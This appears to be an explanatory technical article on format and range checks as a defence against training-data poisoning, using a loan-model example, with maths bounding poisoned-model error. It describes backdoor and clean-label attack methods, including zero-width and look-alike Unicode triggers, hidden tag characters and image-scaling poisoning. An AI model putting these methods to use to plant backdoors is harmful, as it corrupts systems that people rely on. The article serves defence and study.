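# Format and range validation of training data as a defence against poisoning

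## Poisoned training data and the checks on incoming records

Data poisoning means adding or altering training records to change what the trained model does. A training record is one unit of training data, such as a table row, an image with its label, or a prompt with its answer. Format and range validation is among the simplest defences. A program checks each record against fixed rules on structure, type and permitted values before the model trains on it, and the developer rejects or repairs any record that breaks a rule.

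Data poisoning is older than the current generation of AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled software that generates signatures for computer worms. Researchers poisoned spam filters in 2008 and have since poisoned models that work on images, text, audio, and medical and financial tables.

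### How a model learns, and who supplies the records

A lender might keep a table of 1,000 past loans. Each record has four fields: the borrower's age (18 to 100), yearly income (0 to 500,000), the purpose of the loan, and whether the borrower repaid it (yes or no). The lender recognises eight purposes: car, home repair, education, medical costs, business, furniture, wedding and debt consolidation. It wants a model that predicts repayment from the first three fields. The fourth field is the label, the answer the model should learn to give.

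The model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an age, an income and a purpose into a probability of repayment. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the label. If the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment, the loss is small if the borrower repaid and large if they did not. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the average loss over all the records is as low as the algorithm can make it. Training does not check whether an income or a label is true, so a false record affects the parameters in the same way as a genuine one.

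The poisoning share, written α, is the fraction of the final training set that the attacker controls. An attacker who overwrites 30 of the lender's 1,000 records has α = 3%. One who adds 30 records to 1,000 genuine ones has α = 30/1,030, or about 2.9%. Records that a check rejects never reach the final training set and do not count. Since every record has equal weight in the average, the quantity that training minimises splits into two parts:

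L(θ) = (1 − α) · L_genuine(θ) + α · L_poison(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and the two terms on the right are the average losses over the genuine and the poisoned records. A check can weaken the attack by keeping poisoned records out, which lowers α, or by restricting what the remaining ones contain. An attacker who knows the rules will write every record so that it passes, so the check can then only restrict what the poisoned records contain.

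Outsiders can get records into a training set in several ways. *Development-time threats*, part of the AI security guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists changes to data in storage, in transit and at the supplier. It also lists manipulation through ordinary use of a product, such as posting positive reviews from fake accounts so that a shop's system recommends certain goods more often. Insiders can also carry out several of these attacks.

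Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process, but they document three incidents. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified that family. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of interaction with users who had poisoned it. In all three cases, the operator kept updating the model with newly received data. Anyone could send these systems an email, file or message, so a format check would presumably have passed most of what the attackers sent.

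Developers of large generative models face the same problem on a larger scale because they collect text and images from many sources. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before the developer downloads it.

In the lender's case, an applicant can overstate an income, a dishonest broker can submit dozens of invented applications, and an employee with access to the database can change any field. The applicant does not control the label, because the lender records repayment much later. Researchers call an attack clean-label when every poisoned record has a label that a human would consider correct. Vassilev and colleagues regard labelling by an outside party as realistic, and give the example of malware collections, where attackers can submit files but anti-virus signatures supply the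 labels.

Where a check runs also matters, because a rule that runs only on the application form does not check an employee's edit six months later. To detect such edits, OWASP recommends storing hash codes of the data (short fingerprints that change when the data change) and comparing them regularly.

### Three goals of an attacker

The attacker's first possible goal is to lower the model's overall accuracy, so that it makes too many mistakes, on applicants of every kind, for the lender to keep using it. NIST calls this availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such attacks usually show up in the standard performance figures. By then, however, the developer has already trained the model and may have put it into service.

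An attacker may instead want to change a chosen prediction, which NIST classes as targeted poisoning. Suppose a lender's model would refuse a particular applicant a loan. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model approves this applicant and treats almost everyone else as before. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the lender has little reason to investigate.

The remaining goal is to plant a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The attacker might insert records that combine an income of exactly 41,237 with the purpose "wedding" and the label "yes". If the model learns the association, anyone who later applies with that income and purpose is approved. A backdoor therefore requires influence over both the training data and the input at the time of use. Developers mostly test with normal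 cases, so they tend to miss a trigger that hardly ever occurs in them.

OWASP and NIST use different terms for poisoning attacks. OWASP uses two categories. "Sabotage" causes unwanted results on regular inputs, while "targeted" poisoning, also called a "backdoor", causes unwanted responses to specific inputs. NIST separates attacks on chosen predictions from backdoor attacks. This distinction is useful for judging a defence because a backdoor depends on a repeated pattern in the training records, whereas an attack on one applicant does not need one.

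### Format checks, range checks and the permitted set

A format check tests whether a program can parse a record, whether the record has the required fields and types, and whether it follows the encoding rules. A record in the loan table must have four fields, with whole numbers for age and income and text in the expected character encoding for the other two.

A range check tests whether each value lies between set limits or appears in a list of allowed values. It covers the limits on age and income, the list of eight purposes and the two possible labels. A loan with the purpose "boat" passes the format check because "boat" is text, but fails the range check because it is not one of the eight purposes. The format check has to come first because a program must read an age as a number before it can compare it with the limits of 18 and 100.

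The following records show the possible outcomes.

| Age | Income | Purpose | Repaid | Format check | Range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thirty-four | 42,000 | car | yes | fails: age is text | not reached |
| 34 | 42,000,000 | car | yes | passes | fails: income above 500,000 |
| 34 | 42,000 | car | yes (in truth: no) | passes | passes |

The last row describes a real borrower who did not repay, but somebody has changed the label. Any rule on structure or values that rejected this row would also reject a truthful record of another 34-year-old who earned 42,000, bought a car and repaid the loan, because the two records are identical. Only information from outside the table could tell them apart. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, used false labels in about the simplest way possible, by adding exact copies of a row with the wrong label.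 These copies made up at most 1.2% of the rows available to the models.

The permitted set, written C, contains every record that passes both checks. For the loan table, there are 83 possible ages, 500,001 possible incomes, eight purposes and two labels, so C contains 83 × 500,001 × 8 × 2, or about 664 million, different records. The lender holds 1,000 loans. The checks exclude an unlimited number of malformed and absurd records, but they still leave the attacker a very large number to choose from. A poisoned record in C is called in-range poison.

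Format and range checks test each record against rules that do not depend on the other records, whereas an outlier filter removes records that lie far from the rest of the data. If one applicant has an income of 480,000 in a table where everyone else earns less than 90,000, the record passes the range check because 480,000 is below the limit. An outlier filter might well remove it, and if the applicant really earns that much, the lender loses a valid record.

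A fixed limit accepts any value within its range, however unusual. An outlier filter can catch unusual values within that range, but it compares them with data that the attacker may have partly supplied. For example, fifty invented applicants with incomes near 480,000 make the fifty-first look less exceptional. Such records do not shift a fixed limit, provided that the developer set it without relying on poisoned data.

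### Origin in data-quality engineering

Companies developed these checks to catch accidental faults rather than attacks, because machine-learning software tends to keep running when its input goes wrong. If a supplier starts to send income in thousands, or a software update leaves the age field empty, an ordinary program may crash and alert engineers to the fault. A training pipeline will often train on the faulty data and produce a worse model, and the engineers may not find out until weeks later.

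*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for detecting anomalies in the data that enter machine-learning pipelines. The system is part of TFX, the company's platform for building and running models, and hundreds of product teams used it to monitor and validate several petabytes of production data a day. The difficulties the paper discusses include pipelines that keep running despite unexpected patterns in the data, data that arrive without a schema (a written description of the expected fields and values), and differences between the data used in training and the data in live use.

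Zinkevich and colleagues report earlier detection of errors, better models from better data, and fewer engineering hours spent on debugging. These are good reasons to run such a system, but they are not evidence about poisoning. If a supplier sends income in the wrong unit by accident, the fault will appear in every record and a single limit will expose it. An attacker can adapt to the check by looking up the limit, or finding it by trial, and keeping false values below it.

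The later paper *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) also focuses on errors in input data that harm a model's performance. In a case study at a large technology company, its method raised precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier approach. This helps engineers who have to investigate each alarm, but precision does not measure how many deliberately false records get through.

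### What current guidance asks for

The EU AI Act is the only one of the three main documents here with legal force, and the least specific about technique. Article 15(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the technical solutions for high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It names data poisoning as a threat but does not mention format checks, range checks or data validation in general, and providers must work out which measures suit the circumstances and the risks. The obligation applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

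In NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, Vassilev and colleagues suggest defending against targeted poisoning with "data sanitization and validation", access controls, and records of where a dataset came from. They do not specify what the validation should test, and their sections on poisoning and supply-chain attacks do not mention format or range checks.

In the taxonomy, "sanitization" means removing poisoned records before training, on the assumption that they typically differ from the regular ones. The examples, which aren't format rules either, include outlier detection, clustering, and a method that drops a record if the model's accuracy falls when the record is added. For datasets that developers download from the web, Vassilev and colleagues describe a basic integrity check in which the publisher provides cryptographic hashes and the downloader compares them. A matching hash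 shows that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash, but the file may still contain records that were false from the start.

Only OWASP names both format and range checks. It asks developers to verify regularly that data meet requirements "regarding format and being in the allowed range of values". It lists this as a standard data quality control, alongside version histories and provenance records, and treats detecting anomalous records as a separate measure.

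OWASP also calls the standard controls "not sufficient" for AI systems, since an attacker may alter data on purpose. It says they can help "somewhat" to detect malicious changes, but gives no figure. OWASP adds that the ISO/IEC 5259 series, a set of international standards on data quality for machine learning, offers no approach to detecting malicious changes as such, but that ordinary quality control will still find those that violate a data-quality rule. How much protection this gives depends on how many attacks must break a rule to work.

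## Format checks and the attacks they stop

A validator is a program that checks incoming records in a fixed series of steps. It parses each record, converts it to a standard form, checks value types, looks for missing fields, compares categories with the list of allowed values, and applies structural rules that involve several values. Comparing categories with a list is strictly speaking a range check, but validators usually do it in the same pass.

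The rules for format checks come from a schema. According to *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a schema records the expected type of each feature, whether it must be present, how many values it may have, and which categories to expect. Some tools draft the schema automatically. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes how TensorFlow Data Validation, part of Google's TFX platform, derives a schema from earlier datasets and asks a user to approve it. This approval matters for security because poisoned records in the earlier data could add a false entry to the list of allowed values.

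### Parsing and conversion to one standard form

Parsing turns the bytes of a file into named fields with values. Suppose a loan record arrives as JSON, a common text format for data, and contains the income field twice, first as 42,000 and then as 42,000,000. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the validator's parser keeps the first and the training program's parser keeps the last, the validator approves 42,000 and the model is trained on 42,000,000. A strict parser rejects any record with a repeated field.

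The validator must then convert all records to the same encoding, units and characters before it compares any value with a limit. For example, a broker might enter an income of 42,000 "per month", which comes to 504,000 a year. If the lender's limit is 500,000 a year, a validator that checks the limit before converting will wrongly accept the record. Both of these examples are based on reasoning about how such programs work, not on recorded attacks.

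### Invisible and look-alike characters

Text needs the most work at the conversion step. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and letters from different alphabets that look identical. An attacker can use either kind as a trigger, because a human reviewer sees ordinary text while the model receives different characters.

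*BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in language models, identified 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 ASCII control characters that could serve as triggers. A zero-width character inside a word made the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, treat the word as unknown. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) replaced letters with look-alikes in a small part of the training texts and gave those texts the attacker's label. The tokenizer turned the altered letters into a sequence of unrecognisable tokens, which acted as the trigger. Later attacks on text-to-image models also used look-alike letters, with the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek "o" in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) and the Cyrillic "a" in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024).

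Invisible characters still reach newer models. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) cites earlier findings that the tokenizers of large language models keep Unicode "tag" characters, an invisible copy of the ASCII set, as distinct tokens. Twelve of them can spell "Reply VIOLET" without appearing on the screen. The paper tested instructions hidden in prompts, not poisoned training data, but a character that reaches the model as its own token could presumably serve as a trigger too.

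Unicode normalisation removes only some of these triggers. It relies on two kinds of equivalence, which *Data interference* (2025) explains. Canonically equivalent characters, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent, should always look and behave the same. Compatible characters, such as an ordinary and a full-width "A", share an abstract meaning but look different. The Latin and Cyrillic "o" are different letters and equivalent in neither sense, so they survive normalisation, as do zero-width spaces. To remove these triggers, the validator needs a whitelist of permitted characters or a table that maps look-alikes to a single letter. *Hidden Backdoors* mentions that the Unicode Consortium has compiled such a table.

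A whitelist is easy to apply to English product reviews but much harder with multilingual text. Persian spelling, for instance, uses the zero-width non-joiner, which is also one of the two characters in a binary code that *Reverse CAPTCHA* uses to hide messages.

The validator can delete a forbidden character or reject the whole record. Deletion removes the trigger but leaves the attacker's label in the training set, so a hostile review may still be labelled as praise. Rejection removes both, but also discards genuine records with stray characters, which are common in text copied from web pages. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of security flaws in systems built around language models, recommends comparing the raw bytes with the normalised text, raising an alert where they differ, and logging every character that normalisation drops. With the log, the developer can find patterns that silent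 deletion would hide. For example, the same invisible character in forty records with the same label is good reason to suspect an attack.

The case for using these measures against character triggers again rests on reasoning rather than measurement, because a model cannot learn a pattern that never reaches it. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested a related defence on program code, in which ten language models rewrote poisoned samples in a standard style, with 100 samples for each type of attack. This almost entirely neutralised triggers that consisted of inserted code, but triggers that replaced existing code with an equivalent form survived much more often. Normalisation seems to work better against triggers that add something to a record than against triggers that consist of a choice between two legitimate ways of writing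 the same thing.

### Non-finite numbers and whole numbers

A type check tests whether the age is a number and the purpose is text. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point format, which also includes infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. Many programs read the text "nan" in a data file as a valid floating-point value, so a check on the type alone lets it through.

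One such record can destroy a model. Suppose the lender trains a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of repayment, p. The gradient states how the loss changes with each weight. For a single record and the weight of input j, it is

g_j = (p − y) · x_j

where x_j is the value of the input and y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. If the income is NaN, then p is NaN, and so is g_j for every input, including the age, whose own value is perfectly normal. The training program averages the gradients of a batch of B records and moves the weights θ by a small multiple η of the average:

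θ_new = θ − η · (g_1 + … + g_B) / B

Here g_1 to g_B are the gradients of the B records. Any sum that contains NaN is NaN, so every weight becomes NaN and stays that way for the rest of training.

Under the rules of floating-point arithmetic, a single NaN ("not a number") or infinite value makes an average non-finite. Averages are also fragile when all the numbers are finite. In federated learning, participants compute updates to a model and a server combines them. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the plain mean of K updates a breakdown point of 1/K, so a single malicious participant can move the result far from the honest average.

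An attacker gains little from NaN beyond wasting a training run, because the model stops producing usable output and the developer will notice. Testing that every number is finite prevents this, but the test has to come before the range check. Comparing NaN with a limit always gives false, so a rule that rejects incomes "below 0 or above 500,000" accepts NaN, while a rule that accepts only incomes "of at least 0 and at most 500,000" rejects it.

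The type check can also require whole numbers, which stops some attacks that researchers compute by optimisation. Many text classifiers represent an email or a review by how often each word occurs in it. An optimisation attack adjusts these counts in small steps to find the most damaging record, and may produce a count of 0.37 for a word. No actual text has such a count, as *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) assumes a defender who discards every record that breaks the input rules, including the rule that word counts are non-negative whole numbers.

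Requiring word counts to be whole numbers stops the naive version of the attack, but attackers can round the counts. In *Certified Defenses*, an attack that obeyed this rule still raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. The rule also has no effect on an attacker who can only send in emails or reviews, because the developer's own program counts the words and so always produces whole numbers. The rule is useful for datasets that arrive as finished tables of counts.

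### Missing fields, categories and structural rules

Missing values usually come from faults. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) gives the example of a mobile app whose feedback logging breaks, so that the features derived from it become null (empty) or −1 until an engineer repairs the logging. A required-field check catches the null, but the −1 has the right type, so only a limit on the value will catch it.

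An attacker could also leave a field empty on purpose. If every genuine application states an income, a few dozen records that omit it and are labelled "yes" might teach the model to approve anyone who leaves the field blank. A validator that rejects incomplete records removes both the trigger and the false labels. Many pipelines instead fill the gap with an estimated value, which *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) describes as a way to make training data more complete. That repair would remove the trigger but leave the false labels in the training data.

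The list of allowed categories stops triggers that use a value outside it, such as the purpose "boat" in the lender's table. Such a value makes an effective trigger because it never occurs in genuine records, so the model sees no contrary examples as it learns to link the value to the attacker's label. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) note in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that categorical fields may not accept such values, which is one reason they also build triggers from values within the normal range.

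Structural rules apply to combinations of values. Because models calculate with numbers, the training program usually turns a category into a one-hot code. For the lender's eight purposes, this is a row of eight entries, with a 1 for the purpose that applies and a 0 for the others. Pleiter and colleagues state the rule that every entry must be 0 or 1 and the entries must sum to 1.

A validator has to check both that each entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries sum to 1. A record with a 1 for "car" and another for "wedding" passes the first check, but its sum is 2. A record with 0.5 for each of the two purposes has the correct sum but invalid entries. Pleiter and colleagues expect a trigger that breaks the encoding rule to be easier to detect, but they base this on the encoding, not on a measured detection rate. The lender can avoid the problem altogether by accepting the purpose only as a word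 and computing the code itself.

### Image scaling, and why the check must read what the model reads

All these rules depend on the validator and the model receiving the same value. If software changes a record after the check, the model receives a value that the validator never checked. For text, *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the tokenizers in the safety software and the production model handle invisible and look-alike characters the same way. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in images.

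An image model takes images of a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels for the classifier VGG19, and the training software shrinks larger images to fit. In 2019 Xiao and colleagues showed that an attacker can make an image that shows a cat at full size and a dog after shrinking. A reviewer who opens the file sees a cat with the label "cat", but the model learns from a picture of a dog with that label.

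Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to the pixels that scaling algorithms ignore. To compute one pixel of the small image, the algorithm combines the pixels in a window of width σ. If the image shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, neighbouring windows lie β pixels apart. The share of pixels that affect the result, r, is then at most

r ≤ σ² / β²

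The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies a single source pixel for each output pixel, so σ is 1. When it shrinks an image from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 pixels, β is 4 and only one source pixel in sixteen affects the output. The attacker changes only those pixels.

The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to a source image S (the cat) that produces a target image T (the dog) after scaling:

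minimise ‖Δ‖², subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε for every pixel

The number ε is a small tolerance. A further condition keeps every pixel of the altered image between 0 and 255, so the image always passes a range check on pixel values. The attacker has to know the scaling algorithm and the model's input size, but common software libraries offer few options, and an outsider can work out the settings by sending test images.

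Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the technique to hide poisoned training data. They enlarged photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset to 256 × 256 pixels for a classifier that takes 32 × 32. In the first experiment, they put a black square in the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels to a target class. With 5% of the training data changed, the model assigned almost every test image with the square to that class. The success rate was the same when they used the technique to hide the square in the full-size training images, although some noise remained at that spot.

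Their second experiment was a clean-label attack. They blended a copy of one test image, at 30% opacity, into correctly labelled images of another class so that the model would assign the test image to that class. Scaling made the copy impossible to notice even on close inspection and reduced the attack's success only slightly.

The published remedy is to scale in a way that uses every pixel. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling, which takes the plain average of each block of pixels. The new attacks they designed against it still produced the target image every time, but they had to overwrite so much of the source, often about half its pixels, that the target was visible at full size in all cases.

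Pillow, the imaging library that PyTorch uses, offers similar protection because it widens the window as β grows, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. In a study, 36 participants always spotted the standard attack against Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. An attack adapted to Pillow failed on all 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling and on 119 of 120 with bicubic.

Developers who must keep a vulnerable algorithm can first apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel that the algorithm will use with the median of its neighbours. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the manipulated images, and left about 99% of predictions on unmodified images unchanged. Its running time grows with the square of β, but it was almost ten times faster than one pass through VGG19.

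In 2022, *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* qualified these 2020 results by finding most scaling defences ineffective against an attacker who also exploits weaknesses in the protected model. That study concerned attacks on models that were already trained, so it does not show that poisoned training images would get past area scaling.

Robust scaling also blocks an attack without revealing that anyone attempted it. Early detectors shrank an image, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. Quiring and Rieck found that these detectors missed small backdoor squares. One detector caught 94.5% of the clean-label images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detection rate dropped considerably once attackers accounted for it.

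Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, looked instead for peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which appear because the changed pixels lie at regular intervals. Their best test identified every attack that replaced the whole image. For small triggers, the best accuracy was about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who knew about the frequency tests could evade them. Methods that examine the pixels directly were harder to evade, so the researchers advise using both.

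For training data, a developer can also run every check, and any human review, on the scaled-down image that the model will learn from. A reviewer would then see the dog labelled "cat". This advice is based on reasoning, but it agrees with Quiring and Rieck, who place direct defences against poisoning after the scaling step.

### Correct format and false content

These steps do not show whether a record is true. The earlier loan record with the changed label would pass them all, and a harmful answer to a prompt can be valid JSON. Format rules therefore stop attacks that need an impossible value and attackers who do not know the rules. To discover that a broker has invented a borrower, the lender has to check evidence outside the record, such as whether any repayments reached its accounts.

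## How a range limit caps the influence of one record

In some cases, a range check puts an exact limit on the damage that forged records can do. The simplest case is an average.

### The cap on an average

Suppose an attacker has forged 50 of the lender's 1,000 records, and the other 950 borrowers have an average age of 40. If the attacker enters an age of 1,000,000 in every forged record, the average age in the table becomes

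(950 × 40 + 50 × 1,000,000) / 1,000 = 50,038

If a range check rejects every age above 100, the most the attacker can do is enter 100 in all 50 records:

(950 × 40 + 50 × 100) / 1,000 = 43

The same calculation works for any numerical field. Let μ be the mean of the genuine values, v the mean of the forged ones and α the poisoning share. The mean of the whole table is (1 − α)μ + αv, which differs from μ by α(v − μ). If b is the upper limit, v cannot exceed b, so

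increase in the mean ≤ α(b − μ)

In the example, the mean can rise by at most 0.05 × (100 − 40) = 3 years. With a lower limit a, the mean can fall by at most α(μ − a), which here is 0.05 × (40 − 18) = 1.1 years. The mean therefore stays between 38.9 and 43, whatever ages the attacker chooses.

If one record among 1,000 is forged, the forged fraction α is 0.001 and the mean age can rise by at most 0.06 years. Without an upper limit on age, the increase is unbounded, and a single age of 1,000,000 adds about 1,000 years to the mean.

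The cap is only useful if the limit is fairly close to the genuine mean. Suppose genuine borrowers earn 45,000 on average, and the lender sets its income limit at 500,000 to admit the occasional very high earner. If 50 forged records make up 5% of the data, the attacker can raise the average income by 0.05 × (500,000 − 45,000) = 22,750, about half its true value, and every forged record passes the check.

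The cap also grows in proportion to α, so an attacker who forges 100 records instead of 50 can move the mean twice as far under the same limit. The cap applies only to means, because other quantities, such as the slope of a regression line, depend on the forged values differently.

### Measuring the permitted set for a linear classifier

The logistic regression from the earlier example is a linear classifier. Such a model adds a constant c to the weighted sum of the inputs, and predicts one class if the resulting score is positive and the other if it is negative:

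score = w·x + c, where w·x = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d

The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary. In the lender's model, they have a repayment probability of 50%.

A forged record generally pulls harder on such a model the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, therefore measure how far the permitted set extends in the direction of the weights. They call this the projected constraint size:

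Size_w(C) = max w·x − min w·x, over all records in C

It is the gap between the highest and the lowest score that a permitted record can reach, since the constant c cancels out.

If each input has its own range, from a_j to b_j, the permitted set is a box, and the size is easy to calculate. To reach the highest score, an attacker sets an input to b_j if its weight is positive and to a_j if its weight is negative. The lowest score needs the opposite choices. Each input therefore contributes |w_j|(b_j − a_j) to the gap:

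Size_w(C) = |w_1|(b_1 − a_1) + … + |w_d|(b_d − a_d)

Suppose the lender's model has a weight of 0.02 per year of age and 0.00001 per unit of income. Age contributes 0.02 × 82 = 1.64, and income contributes 0.00001 × 500,000 = 5. Halving the income limit would remove 2.5 from the total, more than any limit on age could remove. A developer who wants to tighten the limits should therefore calculate this product for each input first.

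Structural rules also reduce the size. The eight loan purposes enter the model as a one-hot code. Suppose four of them have a weight of 0.4 and the other four −0.4. If the validator checked only that each entry is 0 or 1, a record could claim all four favourable purposes at once, or all four unfavourable ones, and the code would contribute 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 to the size. Requiring the entries to sum to 1 allows only one purpose per record and cuts the contribution to 0.8. The total for the loan table is then 1.64 + 5 + 0.8 = 7.44.

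When weights have a fixed size, each additional input raises the largest total that one record can produce. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If every weight has a size of 0.01, each pixel can contribute at most 0.01, and all of them together at most 7.84. The IMDB film reviews in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* contain 89,527 different words. With the same weights and a range of 0 to 1 for each word, the total can reach about 895.

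Training may well make the weights smaller when there are many inputs, but this does not remove the effect. Even if the squares of the weights add up to 1, the size of a box with d inputs between 0 and 1 can reach √d, which is 28 for the digits and 299 for the reviews. Many narrow ranges can therefore leave an attacker as much room as one very wide range.

### An upper bound on the error of a poisoned model

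Suya and colleagues use the projected constraint size to bound the damage that any attack can do to overall accuracy. They assume an attacker who knows the genuine data and the training method and can add any records in C. The ratio of added to genuine records is ε, so the poisoned share of the training set is α = ε/(1 + ε).

The bound needs a loss function. A common choice for linear classifiers is the hinge loss. If the two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, it is

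loss = max(0, 1 − y · score)

A record with the label +1 and a score of 3 has a loss of 0. If its score is −3, the loss is 4, and it keeps growing as the record moves further to the wrong side. For a model trained on the genuine records alone, with weights w, the bound is then

error after the best attack ≤ L_genuine + ε · (1 + Size_w(C))

The left side is the share of genuine cases that the poisoned model gets wrong. L_genuine is the clean model's average loss on genuine cases, which is small if the two classes are easy to separate. The last term is the highest loss a poisoned record can have under the clean model, multiplied by the ratio of poisoned to genuine records. For other loss functions of the same general kind, a different function of the size replaces 1 + Size_w(C).

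The proof has four steps:

1. Every wrong prediction has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate of the poisoned model cannot exceed its average loss on genuine cases.
2. The loss on the poisoned records is never negative, so adding it can only make the total larger.
3. Training chose the poisoned model because it had the lowest total loss on genuine and poisoned records together. The clean model's total on the same records must be at least as high.
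4. Under the clean model, no poisoned record can have a loss above 1 + Size_w(C).

The fourth step holds only if the clean model's decision boundary crosses the permitted set, so that some permitted inputs score above zero and others below it. No score can then be further from zero than the size of the set. If every permitted input instead scored between 10 and 12, the size would be just 2, which suggests a maximum loss of 3, but a record with a score of 12 and the label −1 would have a loss of 13. Suya and colleagues state this condition in the proof but not in the theorem. They expect it to hold in practice because the genuine records normally lie inside the permitted set and the boundary runs between them.

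For the loan table, with an average clean loss of 0.1 and ε of 3%, the bound is 0.1 + 0.03 × (1 + 7.44), or about 35%. If the size were 29 instead of 7.44, the bound would reach 100% and rule nothing out. The bound is therefore most useful for models with few inputs and tight limits. A high bound does not prove that a damaging attack exists.

### An exact result for a single input

Suya and colleagues calculate the exact effect of the best attack in one simple case. The model has a single input between −u and u, and its weight can only be +1 or −1. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow bell curves of the same width. The attacker does the most damage by placing all the poisoned records at the two ends of the range, each with the label that belongs to the opposite end.

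Suppose the classes are centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The clean model separates them at zero and misclassifies 2.3% of cases. Training could also produce the reversed model, which misclassifies almost every case. But the reversed model has an average hinge loss of 3.00 on genuine records, compared with 0.08 for the clean model, so training never produces it without poison.

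Poisoned records at the limits have an average loss of 1 + u under the correct model and zero loss under the reversed one. With ε at 3%, training therefore produces the reversed model once 0.03 × (1 + u) exceeds 2.92, or when u is above about 96, and the error jumps to 97.7%. Below that point, the attacker can only shift the boundary slightly, which raises the error from 2.3% to 2.4%.

Nearly all the genuine values in this example lie between −5 and 5. A limit of 10 would therefore be loose but safe, while a limit of 100 would let the attacker reverse the model. Tightening the limit from 10 to 5 would add no protection. The threshold is sharp because the example allows only two possible weights. An ordinary linear classifier can change its weights gradually, and the measured effect of wider limits is also gradual.

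### Results on benchmark datasets

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks on seven datasets, with poisoned records equal to 3% of the genuine ones and no outlier filter. They attacked two kinds of linear classifier, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), which uses the hinge loss. Three of the datasets are pairs of MNIST digits. Adult contains census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains emails to sort into spam and legitimate mail. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

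The table shows the effect of the best attack on each dataset. Its last column gives the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the projected constraint size.

| Dataset | SVM error without poison (%) | Increase, SVM (points) | Increase, logistic regression (points) | Class gap ÷ size (SVM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
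| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 0.01 |

The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed greatly between datasets. A model's error without poison poorly predicted this damage. The model for Adult was wrong in more than a fifth of cases before poisoning but lost little accuracy under attack, whereas the almost perfect model for Filtered Enron failed badly.

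For Enron and Dogfish, the researchers set the limits of each input at the smallest and largest values in the genuine training and test data. Any narrower range would reject a genuine record. The attack on Enron still raised the error by more than 30 points, so a developer cannot assume that limits this tight are safe.

The last column offers a partial explanation. In MNIST 1–7, the gap between the classes is 23% of the range of scores open to the attacker. In Enron it is about 1%, so a poisoned email can lie very far from both classes without breaking a limit. *Certified Defenses* similarly attributes the weakness of IMDB to the dataset's many irrelevant words, which enlarge the permitted set without moving good and bad reviews further apart.

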